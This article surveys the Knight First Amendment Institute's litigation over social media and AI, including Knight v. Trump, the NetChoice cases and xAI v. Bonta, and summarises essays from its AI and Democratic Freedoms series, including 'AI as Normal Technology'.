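# The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia and its AI and Democratic Freedoms series

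## The institute's founding and its work on social media, 2016 to 2026

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University is an independent nonprofit in New York that works on freedom of speech and of the press in the digital age. It brings lawsuits, publishes scholarship and advocates on policy. In its early years it dealt mostly with social media, surveillance and government secrecy. It later also began working on artificial intelligence, mainly through a project called AI and Democratic Freedoms. The project's best-known essay is "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025).

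Columbia and the Knight Foundation, a large funder of journalism, announced the institute in May 2016 with $60 million in funding. Each promised $5 million for operations and $25 million for the endowment. They founded it partly because newspapers had long paid for the lawsuits that made free-speech law, and fewer of them could still afford to. In a survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *Knight, Columbia commit $60 million to launch digital-era First Amendment center* (2016), 65 percent of editors thought the industry was less able to litigate for First Amendment freedoms than ten years before. Donors from both ends of American politics followed. The Open Society Foundations gave early support, and in 2018 the Charles Koch Foundation pledged $3.25 million for litigation, according to Democracy Fund's *The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University to receive grants* (2018).

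In June 2016 Columbia's president, Lee Bollinger, appointed Jameel Jaffer as founding director. Jaffer came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), where his cases had included challenges to surveillance by the National Security Agency and to the denial of visas to foreign scholars because of their views (Columbia University, 2016). He still leads the institute as executive director. The institute's stated aim is "a system of free expression that is open and inclusive" and that supports self-government (Knight First Amendment Institute, *About the Knight Institute*). This goal is broader than protecting speakers from state interference, which explains why the institute has so often disagreed with other free-speech groups.

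### Whom the First Amendment binds

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press, but it does not bind private companies. The Knight First Amendment Institute (2021) illustrated the difference in an amicus brief, a written argument filed by someone who is not a party to a lawsuit. A school board that excludes a person from a public meeting must explain why and let the person contest it, and so must an official who excludes someone from a social media account used for government business. The law does not require a social media company to offer an explanation or a hearing when it closes that person's account.

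Companies also have First Amendment rights. A newspaper can invoke the amendment against a law that tells it what to print, and a platform can try to do the same. So a user can't invoke the First Amendment against Facebook, but Facebook may be able to use it to challenge a law meant to protect users. Most of the institute's disputes over technology are about how far the amendment protects companies from such laws.

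### The suit over Trump's Twitter account

In July 2017 the institute filed its first major lawsuit, against President Trump and his aides, over seven people whom Trump had blocked on Twitter after they criticised him. The First Amendment was easier to apply because the case concerned a government official. As the institute explains on its case page, *Knight Institute v. Trump*, its lawyers relied on the public forum doctrine, under which a government that opens a space for the public to speak may not shut people out for their opinions. They also argued that the people who remained in the forum lost the chance to hear the critics. A district court agreed in May 2018. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, affirmed the ruling 3–0 in July 2019, and the full court declined 7–2 to rehear the case.

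The administration asked the Supreme Court to review the case, but on the night before Joe Biden's inauguration it told the justices that the case would become moot once Trump left office. The institute agreed that the dispute was over, but said this was because Twitter had already banned Trump for breaking its rules. The cause mattered because courts are more willing to leave a ruling in place when the losing side's own conduct has ended the dispute. In April 2021 the Court nonetheless vacated the appeals ruling, so it no longer counted as precedent, without saying whether it had been right. In the institute's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Lawsuit Over Trump's Now-Defunct Twitter Account* (2021), Jaffer regretted the loss of the precedent but pointed out that other courts had already adopted its reasoning.

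In a separate opinion, Justice Clarence Thomas conceded that parts of the account resembled a public forum, but he was more struck by the company's power to delete it. According to the Free Speech Center's *Biden v. Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University*, he raised the possibility of regulating platforms as common carriers, the legal category for businesses such as telephone companies that must serve everyone. Florida soon made the same argument in court.

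The current test for officials' accounts comes from *Lindke v. Freed* (2024), a case about a city manager's Facebook page. A unanimous Supreme Court held that a blocked user must prove that the official had actual authority to speak for the state on the matter and purported to use that authority in the relevant posts. A president who announces policy online would probably meet both conditions, but a minor official with no power to speak for the city would fail the first, however official the page looked. The Court also warned officials who mix family photographs with public business on one page. Facebook's blocking tool applies to the whole page, so an official who blocks someone from the personal posts may unlawfully block them from the official ones too.

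### Protecting people who study the platforms

Facebook's terms of service forbid automated data collection and accounts created only for research. In August 2018 the institute wrote to the company on behalf of five journalists and researchers to ask for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who follow set rules when studying the platform. More than 200 researchers backed the request in an open letter in June 2019.

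Within a day, the Columbia Journalism Review's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018) raised the obvious objection that fake accounts and automated harvesting were the methods behind Facebook's two worst recent scandals. These were the Russian "troll farm" and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had exploited users' data. Facebook negotiated for months and then refused, saying it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad ones.

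The refusal soon affected two researchers at New York University, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy. They ran Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that let Facebook users donate copies of the advertisements they saw. In October 2020, Facebook demanded that the researchers stop. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts, hours after Edelson had told the company that she and McCoy were studying disinformation about the attack on the US Capitol, according to the institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research* (2020, later updated). The institute represented both researchers.

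After its effort with the company failed, the institute turned to Congress. *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (Abdo, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft bill that would bar civil claims and criminal charges over three research methods: automated collection, data donated by users, and research accounts. This protection would be subject to five conditions.

- The project must aim to inform the public about a matter of public concern, and the data may serve no other purpose.
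- Researchers must take reasonable measures to protect users' privacy.
- No data may go to a government body or help it conduct surveillance.
- Anyone who runs a research account must take reasonable care not to mislead users.
- The project must not materially burden the platform's operation.

The draft addresses Facebook's objection by basing protection on the project rather than the credentials of the person behind it. Anyone could claim the protection, but would have to prove compliance to a court if sued. Abdo and colleagues compared this with medical research, where American law already lets researchers use sensitive health records under conditions. The comparison is fair but limited, because a court that rules after the fact cannot recover data that a dishonest project has already taken. Three senators put the text almost word for word into the draft of their Platform Accountability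 and Transparency Act. The bill still had a safe harbor section when it reached the U.S. Congress in the 2021–2022 session, but it did not pass.

The draft also left platforms free to put up technical barriers. It would stop a platform from suing, but it would not have kept Facebook from disabling Edelson's and McCoy's accounts.

That gap matters more for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. Much of Facebook is visible to any member, whereas a chatbot's output appears only to the user who requested it, so a researcher without an account has little to study. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two commitments for AI companies in *Position: A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour to find its flaws.) The legal commitment resembles the institute's and would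 cover good-faith research that follows established practices for reporting security flaws. The technical one would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Its 23 authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology". The institute published a version of the paper on its blog. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection.

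By 2026 researchers also faced a threat from the government. In March the institute and Protect Democracy filed *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, which challenges an immigration policy aimed at noncitizen researchers, fact-checkers and trust and safety workers, who enforce platforms' rules. Those targeted risk detention, deportation and the loss of their visas. The government says it is fighting the "censorship" of Americans online. The plaintiff, an association of researchers, bases part of its claim on the rights of its American members to hear from and work with foreign colleagues. It also argues that the policy is unlawfully vague. On 14 July the federal district court in Washington stayed the policy while the case continues. The two sides then argued for eleven weeks over the scope of the stay, and on 4 November the court agreed with the researchers that it covers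 a disputed paragraph of the policy.

### How platforms rank posts

While its lawyers fought for access to the platforms, the institute commissioned research on how the platforms work. Its Algorithmic Amplification and Society project studied amplification, the effect of a platform's ranking system on how many people see a given post. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, worked on the project as a visiting scientist in 2022 and 2023, and published a long explanation, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, in March 2023.

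On Narayanan's account the large platforms differ less than their reputations suggest. For each user the system gathers candidate posts and estimates, from past behaviour, how likely the user is to react to each one in various ways. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the highest totals first:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a comment × probability of a comment) + …

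Facebook adopted a ranking formula in 2018, later revealed in leaked documents, that gave a like 1 point and a substantial comment 30. A post with a 20 percent chance of a like and no chance of a comment would score 0.2. A post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 2 percent chance of a substantial comment, perhaps an angry one, would score 0.65 and rank higher. The formula could therefore promote posts that provoked anger even if nobody at the company wanted that. The system has no direct measure of whether people were glad to have read something, so it optimises for their recorded behaviour.

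An experiment on Twitter that the institute published in January 2024 supports this. Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts the ranking algorithm showed people with those they would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. The experiment covered one platform at one moment, and it is stronger evidence of what people see than of how it affects them.

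### The NetChoice cases

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed the first state laws to limit how large platforms moderate what users post. Florida barred platforms from removing political candidates, or from censoring "journalistic enterprises" because of what they publish. Texas went further, barring them from restricting any user's post because of its viewpoint. These are known as must-carry rules. Both states also required platforms to explain individual decisions to the users affected. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, and another industry group challenged both laws. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit blocked Florida's must-carry rules, but the Fifth Circuit upheld the whole Texas law.

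The institute filed briefs in both appeals and again in the Supreme Court, each time rejecting the theories of both sides. The states argued that moderation is conduct and that the First Amendment does not apply to it at all, while the companies argued that nearly any law touching moderation is invalid. Jaffer and Scott Wilkens, who signed the briefs with colleagues, called these the "nothing" theory and the "all" theory, and made their case in The New York Times in December 2021.

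The institute's own position starts from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Constitution protects editorial judgment, and in its Supreme Court brief the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) argued that platforms exercise such judgment when they set and enforce rules about content and when they attach warning labels. The government can still regulate protected judgment, but a law that targets particular content must pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. A content-neutral law faces an intermediate test, which requires it to serve an important interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. In the 1990s the Court upheld a must-carry rule for cable television on that basis, because Congress had shown that cable companies threatened the survival of free broadcasting,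 on which 40 percent of Americans then relied.

Florida and Texas had shown no comparable harm, and the brief concluded that their must-carry rules failed even intermediate scrutiny. Its strongest criticism was of the restrictions on labels, which suppress the platforms' own speech.

The institute thought that Texas's requirement that platforms explain their moderation decisions should be upheld and Florida's struck down. It applied *Zauderer* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, under which government may make a business disclose plain facts about its terms of service unless the duty is unjustified or unduly burdens speech. Texas required platforms to give a reason when they remove a post. The institute took this to mean naming the rule that the user broke, which software can do, and noted that platforms already send automated notices of this kind in Europe. Florida required a "thorough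 rationale" for every restriction, including labels, with damages of up to $100,000 for each violation. Facebook alone had labelled 180 million posts in the months before the 2020 election, and platforms facing such damages might well moderate less.

The institute also wanted to leave room for laws that no legislature had yet passed. Its briefs mention rules on privacy, competition, interoperability (the ability of rival services to connect), data for researchers, and fair procedures for users who lose their accounts. Jaffer complained in the institute's *In Cases Involving Florida and Texas Social Media Laws* (2023) that neither side had given the justices a "compelling or defensible theory" of how the First Amendment applies to social media.

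Critics who sided with the platforms thought this middle position dangerous. The ACLU, Jaffer's old employer, joined the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press in a brief, *NetChoice v. Paxton* (2023), that called for "virtually absolute" protection of editorial judgment. The law professor Eric Goldman made the fullest attack in *Catching Up on the 11th Circuit Appeal in NetChoice v. Moody* (2021). He argued that any power a state gains over platforms will become a precedent against bookstores and newspapers, at a time when politicians are looking for such precedents. He noted that private companies owe nobody due process. He also rejected all five differences that the institute's 2021 brief had drawn between platforms and newspapers. Twitter uses people as well as machines to curate content, for instance, and newspapers do remove material from their archives. He wrote that the brief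 claimed to support the companies but in fact supported neither side.

Some of this seems to have been right. The 2023 brief no longer relied on the contrast between human editors and opaque algorithms, or on the claim that newspapers seldom remove what they have published. Its cover read "in support of neither party". Goldman's larger fear is harder to assess. The institute can reply that courts have applied different standards to cable and print for decades without newspapers losing their protection. But its approach depends on judges distinguishing modest disclosure rules from punitive ones case by case.

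The states' best argument was that the platforms were inconsistent. Florida pointed out that platforms avoid liability in other lawsuits by disclaiming responsibility for what users post, but now described the same feeds as their own speech. Goldman answered that this confuses the Constitution with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for users' posts. Goldman is right about the law, but the institute itself conceded something close to Florida's premise when it wrote that users do not generally attribute posts to the platform's owners. The institute has to answer that the protected speech is the choice of what to host, which can be the company's own even when users wrote the posts.

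In July 2024 the Supreme Court sent both cases back without deciding whether either law is constitutional. All nine justices agreed that the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds such as Facebook's and had not considered what else the laws covered, from direct messages to other services. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) also gave guidance. She wrote that moderating a feed is protected expression and that a state may not interfere with it to correct what the state regards as bias. She added that courts reviewing explanation rules should ask whether they unduly burden expression, citing *Zauderer*. Both points are close to what the institute had urged. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, replied that the holding was narrow and everything beyond it was nonbinding, as the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court sends major internet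 case back to the lower courts* reports. But five justices had joined the guidance in full, so lower courts are likely to follow it.

Kagan expressly did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards of the company's own. Narayanan's description suggests that real feeds are a mixture, because engagement drives the ranking but people choose the weights and write the rules for removal. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners tell a large language model to remove "hateful" posts and the model determines which posts qualify. The dispute over compelled disclosure now extends to AI in *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

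## Generative AI and the AI and Democratic Freedoms series, 2023 to 2026

Barrett's question reached a trial court in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A Florida mother had sued the company after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversation with one of its chatbots. The company invoked the First Amendment and asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, but she refused. Lyons (2026) writes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that a language model's output is speech, and that the parties then settled. According to the University of San Francisco's *AI and the First Amendment*, Conway drew on Barrett's concurrence and reasoned that AI-generated content may not reflect any human's expressive intent.

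If a chatbot's output is protected speech, the right must belong to someone other than the chatbot, which has no constitutional rights. The developer's claim is strongest where the company made a deliberate choice, such as training its model to refuse certain requests, and weaker for a particular sentence that nobody at the company foresaw. A user who drafts a speech with a chatbot can say that the words express the user's own ideas, but can hardly say that of a reply the user neither wanted nor expected.

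The third candidate is the listener. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring Americans to ask in writing before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not need to find any for the foreign senders. Conway similarly let Character Technologies assert its users' rights. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, therefore called it odd that she then worried about editorial decisions, which matter to the rights of speakers and publishers. The criticism is good but doesn't quite settle the matter, because a right to receive speech still presupposes that what the listener receives is speech.

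The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI output is not protected speech, because no one with First Amendment rights communicates anything when a model produces text. He disagrees with what he describes as a growing body of scholarship, which holds that the output is so speech-like that it must be somebody's speech and that the only question is whose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed an amicus brief in *Garcia*, counters that a chatbot's words do reflect people's expressive choices. It also warns that without protection the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

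First Amendment protection would make some lawsuits much harder to win, but it would not end them all, since people can already be liable for speech such as defamation. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

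### What the institute has said

The institute's statements on generative AI have mostly been about other questions. It relied on listeners' rights in its suits over Trump's account and researchers' visas, but the speakers in those cases were people, so those suits are weak evidence of how it would treat a chatbot.

In February 2024 the institute and Columbia's engineering school brought scholars together for a one-day symposium. The programme, *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2024), included a panel on trustworthiness and the First Amendment. The event did not commit the institute to a view on AI output. Jaffer defined public discourse there as the speaking and listening that are part of democratic self-government. Bernard (2024), in *Generative AI, Free Speech, & Public Discourse*, noticed that the speakers said surprisingly little about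 how generative AI in particular affects public discourse and talked more about online speech in general.

They did propose regulation. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wanted a government agency for AI, arguing that chatbots can seem like trustworthy friends while serving the companies that run them. Others asked for safe harbors for researchers and disclosure of training data. Narayanan raised a concern closer to the institute's traditional work. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, liars can dismiss real evidence as fake, and he warned that authoritarian governments could use this problem as an excuse to suppress speech. Katy Glenn Bass, the institute's research director, cautioned against assuming that generative AI was harder to deal with than earlier media crises. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's "Don't Panic (Yet)," which the institute published in 2025, argues that fears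 about generative AI and elections went beyond the evidence.

### xAI v. Bonta

The call for disclosure of training data became law in California that September, when the state enacted Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The duty covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. The law lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) sets out. They fall roughly into these groups:

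- where the data came from: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when the developer collected it and when it first used it;
- what the data contains: the number and types of data points, and any copyrighted or otherwise protected material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- what the developer did with it: how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or modified it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

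xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI has three constitutional claims. It says the state is taking its property, in the form of trade secrets, without compensation. It says the law is too vague to follow. And it says that California is compelling it to speak.

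Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. On the speech claim, he first decided that the disclosures were probably commercial speech because they tell people about a product they might choose. Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech. His example was a consumer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data. xAI objected that California was really trying to influence the output of xAI's models by exposing supposedly biased data. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this. LawAI, a legal research institute, also notes that the law does not require developers to report on bias.

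Bernal was inclined to think that AB 2013 would pass the *Zauderer* test, which the institute had relied on in the NetChoice cases. But he noted that the Supreme Court had seldom applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising, and he used the stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980). Under that test, a state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. He thought it implausible that no consumer could use the information. Still, he found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands too much.

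The other claims failed for lack of detail. xAI had to show that the law would make it publish trade secrets, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* describes its argument as too abstract. xAI also argued that the law was vague because it didn't define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that the company used the word with ease throughout its own complaint.

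xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked for strict scrutiny. The institute filed its brief on 22 July, in support of the state. The summary in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) sets out a "relaxed standard of review" for laws that help accurate information about commercial products and services to circulate. The institute argues that AB 2013 meets this standard because it advances the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. Its Knight First Amendment Institute press statement confines the request to the First Amendment claim, so the institute was not asking the court to reject the trade secret argument.

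This is close to the position it took on disclosure in the NetChoice cases. The choice of standard could later decide the case. Bernal left open whether California could have achieved its aim with a narrower law, and a court that asked only about undue burden would have less reason to pursue that question.

The institute's claim that transparency lets people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens" may help xAI. Bernal's ruling depends on the summaries informing people as consumers. The more the state defends them as a contribution to civic life, the more easily xAI can call them compelled speech on a political subject. The institute's best reply is that the summaries state plain facts about a product, even if voters also find those facts useful.

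The summaries published so far weaken both sides' larger claims. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, found that OpenAI and xAI each described their data in broad groups, such as public internet data and material from third parties. These descriptions don't seem to reveal a trade secret, though xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. They also seem too general to help an artist find out whether a model had trained on a particular drawing.

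The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had published no decision by 28 November, and the disclosure duty remained in force while the district court case was on hold. Legal experts fear that a broad win for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could undo other transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

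### The AI and Democratic Freedoms project

The institute ran its AI research alongside this legal work, in partnership with the philosopher Seth Lazar, its Senior AI Advisor. The institute's project description defines democratic freedoms to include civil and political liberties and "the basic right to stable and functioning democratic institutions". This definition covers far more than speech, which explains why a First Amendment organisation published essays on jobs and bureaucracy. A call for abstracts announced meetings at Columbia in November 2024 and April 2025.

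The main symposium, again co-sponsored by Columbia Engineering, took place on 10 and 11 April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute's programme, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Freedoms* (2025), lists seven panels. The first noted that democracies had nearly agreed on how to regulate narrow AI when ChatGPT arrived, and asked what regulation could still achieve as the global order shifted. Others asked whether AI could help citizens reach agreement, whether general-purpose AI could repair a public sphere that narrow AI had by most accounts harmed, and how society could prepare for much more capable systems. A panel on safety criticised purely technical approaches for overlooking social and institutional ways to reduce risk.

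The panel on free expression came closest to the dispute over chatbot output. Companies train their models to avoid legal liability and public embarrassment, which restricts what users can express with them. These restrictions don't give users a First Amendment claim against a private company. But the panel was also asked to consider political interference in research on AI risks, so it had to think about private and state control together.

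Besides "AI as Normal Technology", the project's essays include two on AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction.

### Agents and how much to let them do

Lazar wrote "AI Agents and Democratic Resilience" with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. The paper examines how agents might affect "the realization of democratic values", in the words of the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The symposium's panel on agents started from the related premise that language models will change society less through the content they generate than through the cognitive resources they give to agents.

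The effect could be good or bad, as a planning dispute shows. A tenant with no time to read a 600-page application could have an agent read it and draft an objection, so more people could take part in decisions that now favour those with lawyers. The property developer could also use agents to send the council thousands of letters of support from residents who do not exist. Inside government, agents could speed up services, but they could also replace officials who might have refused an unlawful order or reported it. Much would then depend on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. For example, a council that can check whether letters come from real residents will cope better than one that only counts them.

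It also matters how often an agent has to consult a person. In "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents", Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang define five levels by the role left to the user. The tenant's objection would look different at each:

1. As an operator, the tenant makes every decision and calls on the agent for small jobs, such as summarising a page or correcting a paragraph.
2. As a collaborator, the tenant shares the work. The agent might analyse the traffic study while the tenant writes about noise, and the tenant can take over the agent's part at any time.
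3. As a consultant, the tenant gives advice while the agent leads. It plans and writes the objection, stopping to ask whether parking or daylight matters more.
4. As an approver, the tenant hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step, such as submitting the objection in the tenant's name.
5. As an observer, the tenant can read a log and switch the agent off. The agent files the objection and answers the council's letters without asking.

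Feng and colleagues mainly argue that an agent's autonomy is a design choice, separate from its capability. A developer could build an agent able to do a whole job alone and still make it work as a collaborator. They suggest that an outside body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given what it can do and where it will be used. Their early ideas for testing an agent's autonomy include finding the least user involvement it needs to perform well enough.

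The framework gives regulators something more precise than a demand for "human oversight". Its weak point is probably the fourth level, because a person who has approved fifty harmless steps may well approve the next one without reading it, which in practice makes them an observer.

### Mediation and organised publics

"Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?", by Michael Henry Tessler and ten co-authors, starts from the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma that it is hard to have mass participation, political equality and serious deliberation all at once. For example, a referendum includes everyone but requires no discussion, while a citizens' assembly allows discussion among a fair sample but leaves out nearly everybody else.

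They use the Habermas Machine to explore whether AI could ease the conflict. Tessler and others at Google DeepMind described this system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose which statements to show the group. Members rank these and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a revised version.

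The experiments involved 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56 percent of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The researchers analysed the wording and found that successful statements incorporated dissenting views while respecting the majority. They replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the UK population.

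The results are respectable and the sample is large, but 56 percent is a modest lead. The human mediators were also ordinary participants given the role, so the study does not show that the machine beats a trained facilitator. The machine's practical advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once, which is directly relevant to the trilemma.

In "AI and Democratic Publics", the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy treats democracy as the aggregation of individual opinions and leaves out organised publics. On this view, people form their opinions by belonging to groups such as unions and tenants' associations, which also give them a way to act together.

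The Habermas Machine closely fits that description of the research. Researchers assemble a group, the system turns its members' individual opinions into a statement, and the group then breaks up. Participants don't have to persuade absent members or keep a promise, and a politician loses nothing by ignoring the statement. Even a perfect score in the experiments would not answer this objection, because they measured agreement and not what people did with it.

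Tessler and colleagues do not have to choose between the two, however. Organisations also have internal disputes, and a tenants' association split over a planning application might find a mediator useful. An experiment could follow the members of such a group for a year to see whether they stayed, attended meetings and won anything from the council. That would test Farrell and Han's concern much better than another comparison of written statements.

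### Other essays in the series

Two of the remaining essays are about assessing AI systems and their risks. Lujain Ibrahim and co-authors argue that testing a model on its own misses harms that build up over repeated use, such as over-reliance, and propose evaluations that study how people and systems interact. Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang want those who govern AI risk to consider the surrounding institutions and people as well as the technology.

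Rachel Kim and co-authors propose an AI Power Disparity Index, which would combine several measures to track how power is shifting among those who shape AI. The economist Daniel Susskind asks what work would remain for people if machines became better at every task. He looks partly to work that people prefer other humans to do, or think humans ought to do for moral reasons.

Farrell returned to the series with the statistician Cosma Shalizi in "AI as Social Technology". They compare AI with older social technologies such as bureaucracy, which also condense large amounts of information so that people can coordinate. They conclude that even artificial general intelligence (AI that could match humans across most intellectual work) does not promise a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

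## The argument of "AI as Normal Technology", April 2025

The Knight First Amendment Institute published "AI as Normal Technology" on 14 April 2025, three days after its symposium ended. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against the idea that AI is on its way to becoming a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. They thought this idea so dominated the debate that people who held it might not notice there was a coherent alternative. They presented that alternative as a worldview and did not try to answer every objection to it.

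"AI as Normal Technology" describes current AI as a tool that people can control, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommends treating it that way. The paper counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and predicts that AI will also transform the economy, but over decades. It objects to treating AI as something like a separate species that decides its own future. Because the paper argues that people and institutions shape what a technology does, its prediction depends partly on its recommendation. If AI did escape control, it might be hard to tell whether the prediction had been wrong or governments had ignored the recommendation.

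### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four things that people often confuse. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads, and it may require new laws, norms and forms of organisation. Most of AI's benefits and harms come from its use, so a sudden advance in methods need not cause a sudden change in the economy.

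The slides for a World Bank talk by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and a speed limit for each stage of the process. They split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks, or standard tests | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
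| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether professionals work better with the product | Models can do things that they can't yet do reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety matters |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The argument depends least on the limit to invention. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades because other ideas were in fashion. They also consider recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, speeding up the next round. They think this is possible, but expect automation to take over AI research gradually. Even unlimited progress in methods would leave the later limits in place, because an AI system can't remove obstacles in the outside world by improving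 its own design (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025).

For the innovation stage, Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the contrast between games and driving. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever mistakes have serious consequences or an organisation's staff rely on knowledge that isn't written down. They therefore distrust benchmarks as a guide to economic effects. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions, and the most important legal work is the hardest to grade.

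On adoption in high-stakes settings, Narayanan and Kapoor draw on their earlier research. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 systems that make decisions about people by predicting something about their future. Some estimate whether a defendant will be rearrested, others whether a child is at risk of maltreatment. According to the 2025 essay, most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques, mainly simple regression on a few hand-picked variables, and none use transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models.

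This is good evidence of a lag, although the list was not a random sample. The cause is less certain. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, because complex models are harder to test. But Wang and colleagues also argued that nobody can predict social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning. If an advanced model would predict no better than an old one, an agency has little reason to buy it, even if it is safe.

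"AI as Normal Technology" illustrates what can go wrong with a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in effect it was sometimes predicting what a doctor already suspected. Epic had claimed a 0.76 to 0.83 chance that the tool would rate a random patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who does not. A 2021 study measured that chance at 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

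Narayanan and Kapoor say such errors are hard to catch in complex models, but Epic's original sepsis tool doesn't fit that explanation well. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a form of logistic regression, one of the older and simpler methods. The tool spread to hundreds of American hospitals within about five years, so the case is better evidence that hospitals should adopt such tools slowly than that they already do. Replacing the tool has been slow, however. Epic released a better version in 2022, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original in August 2025.

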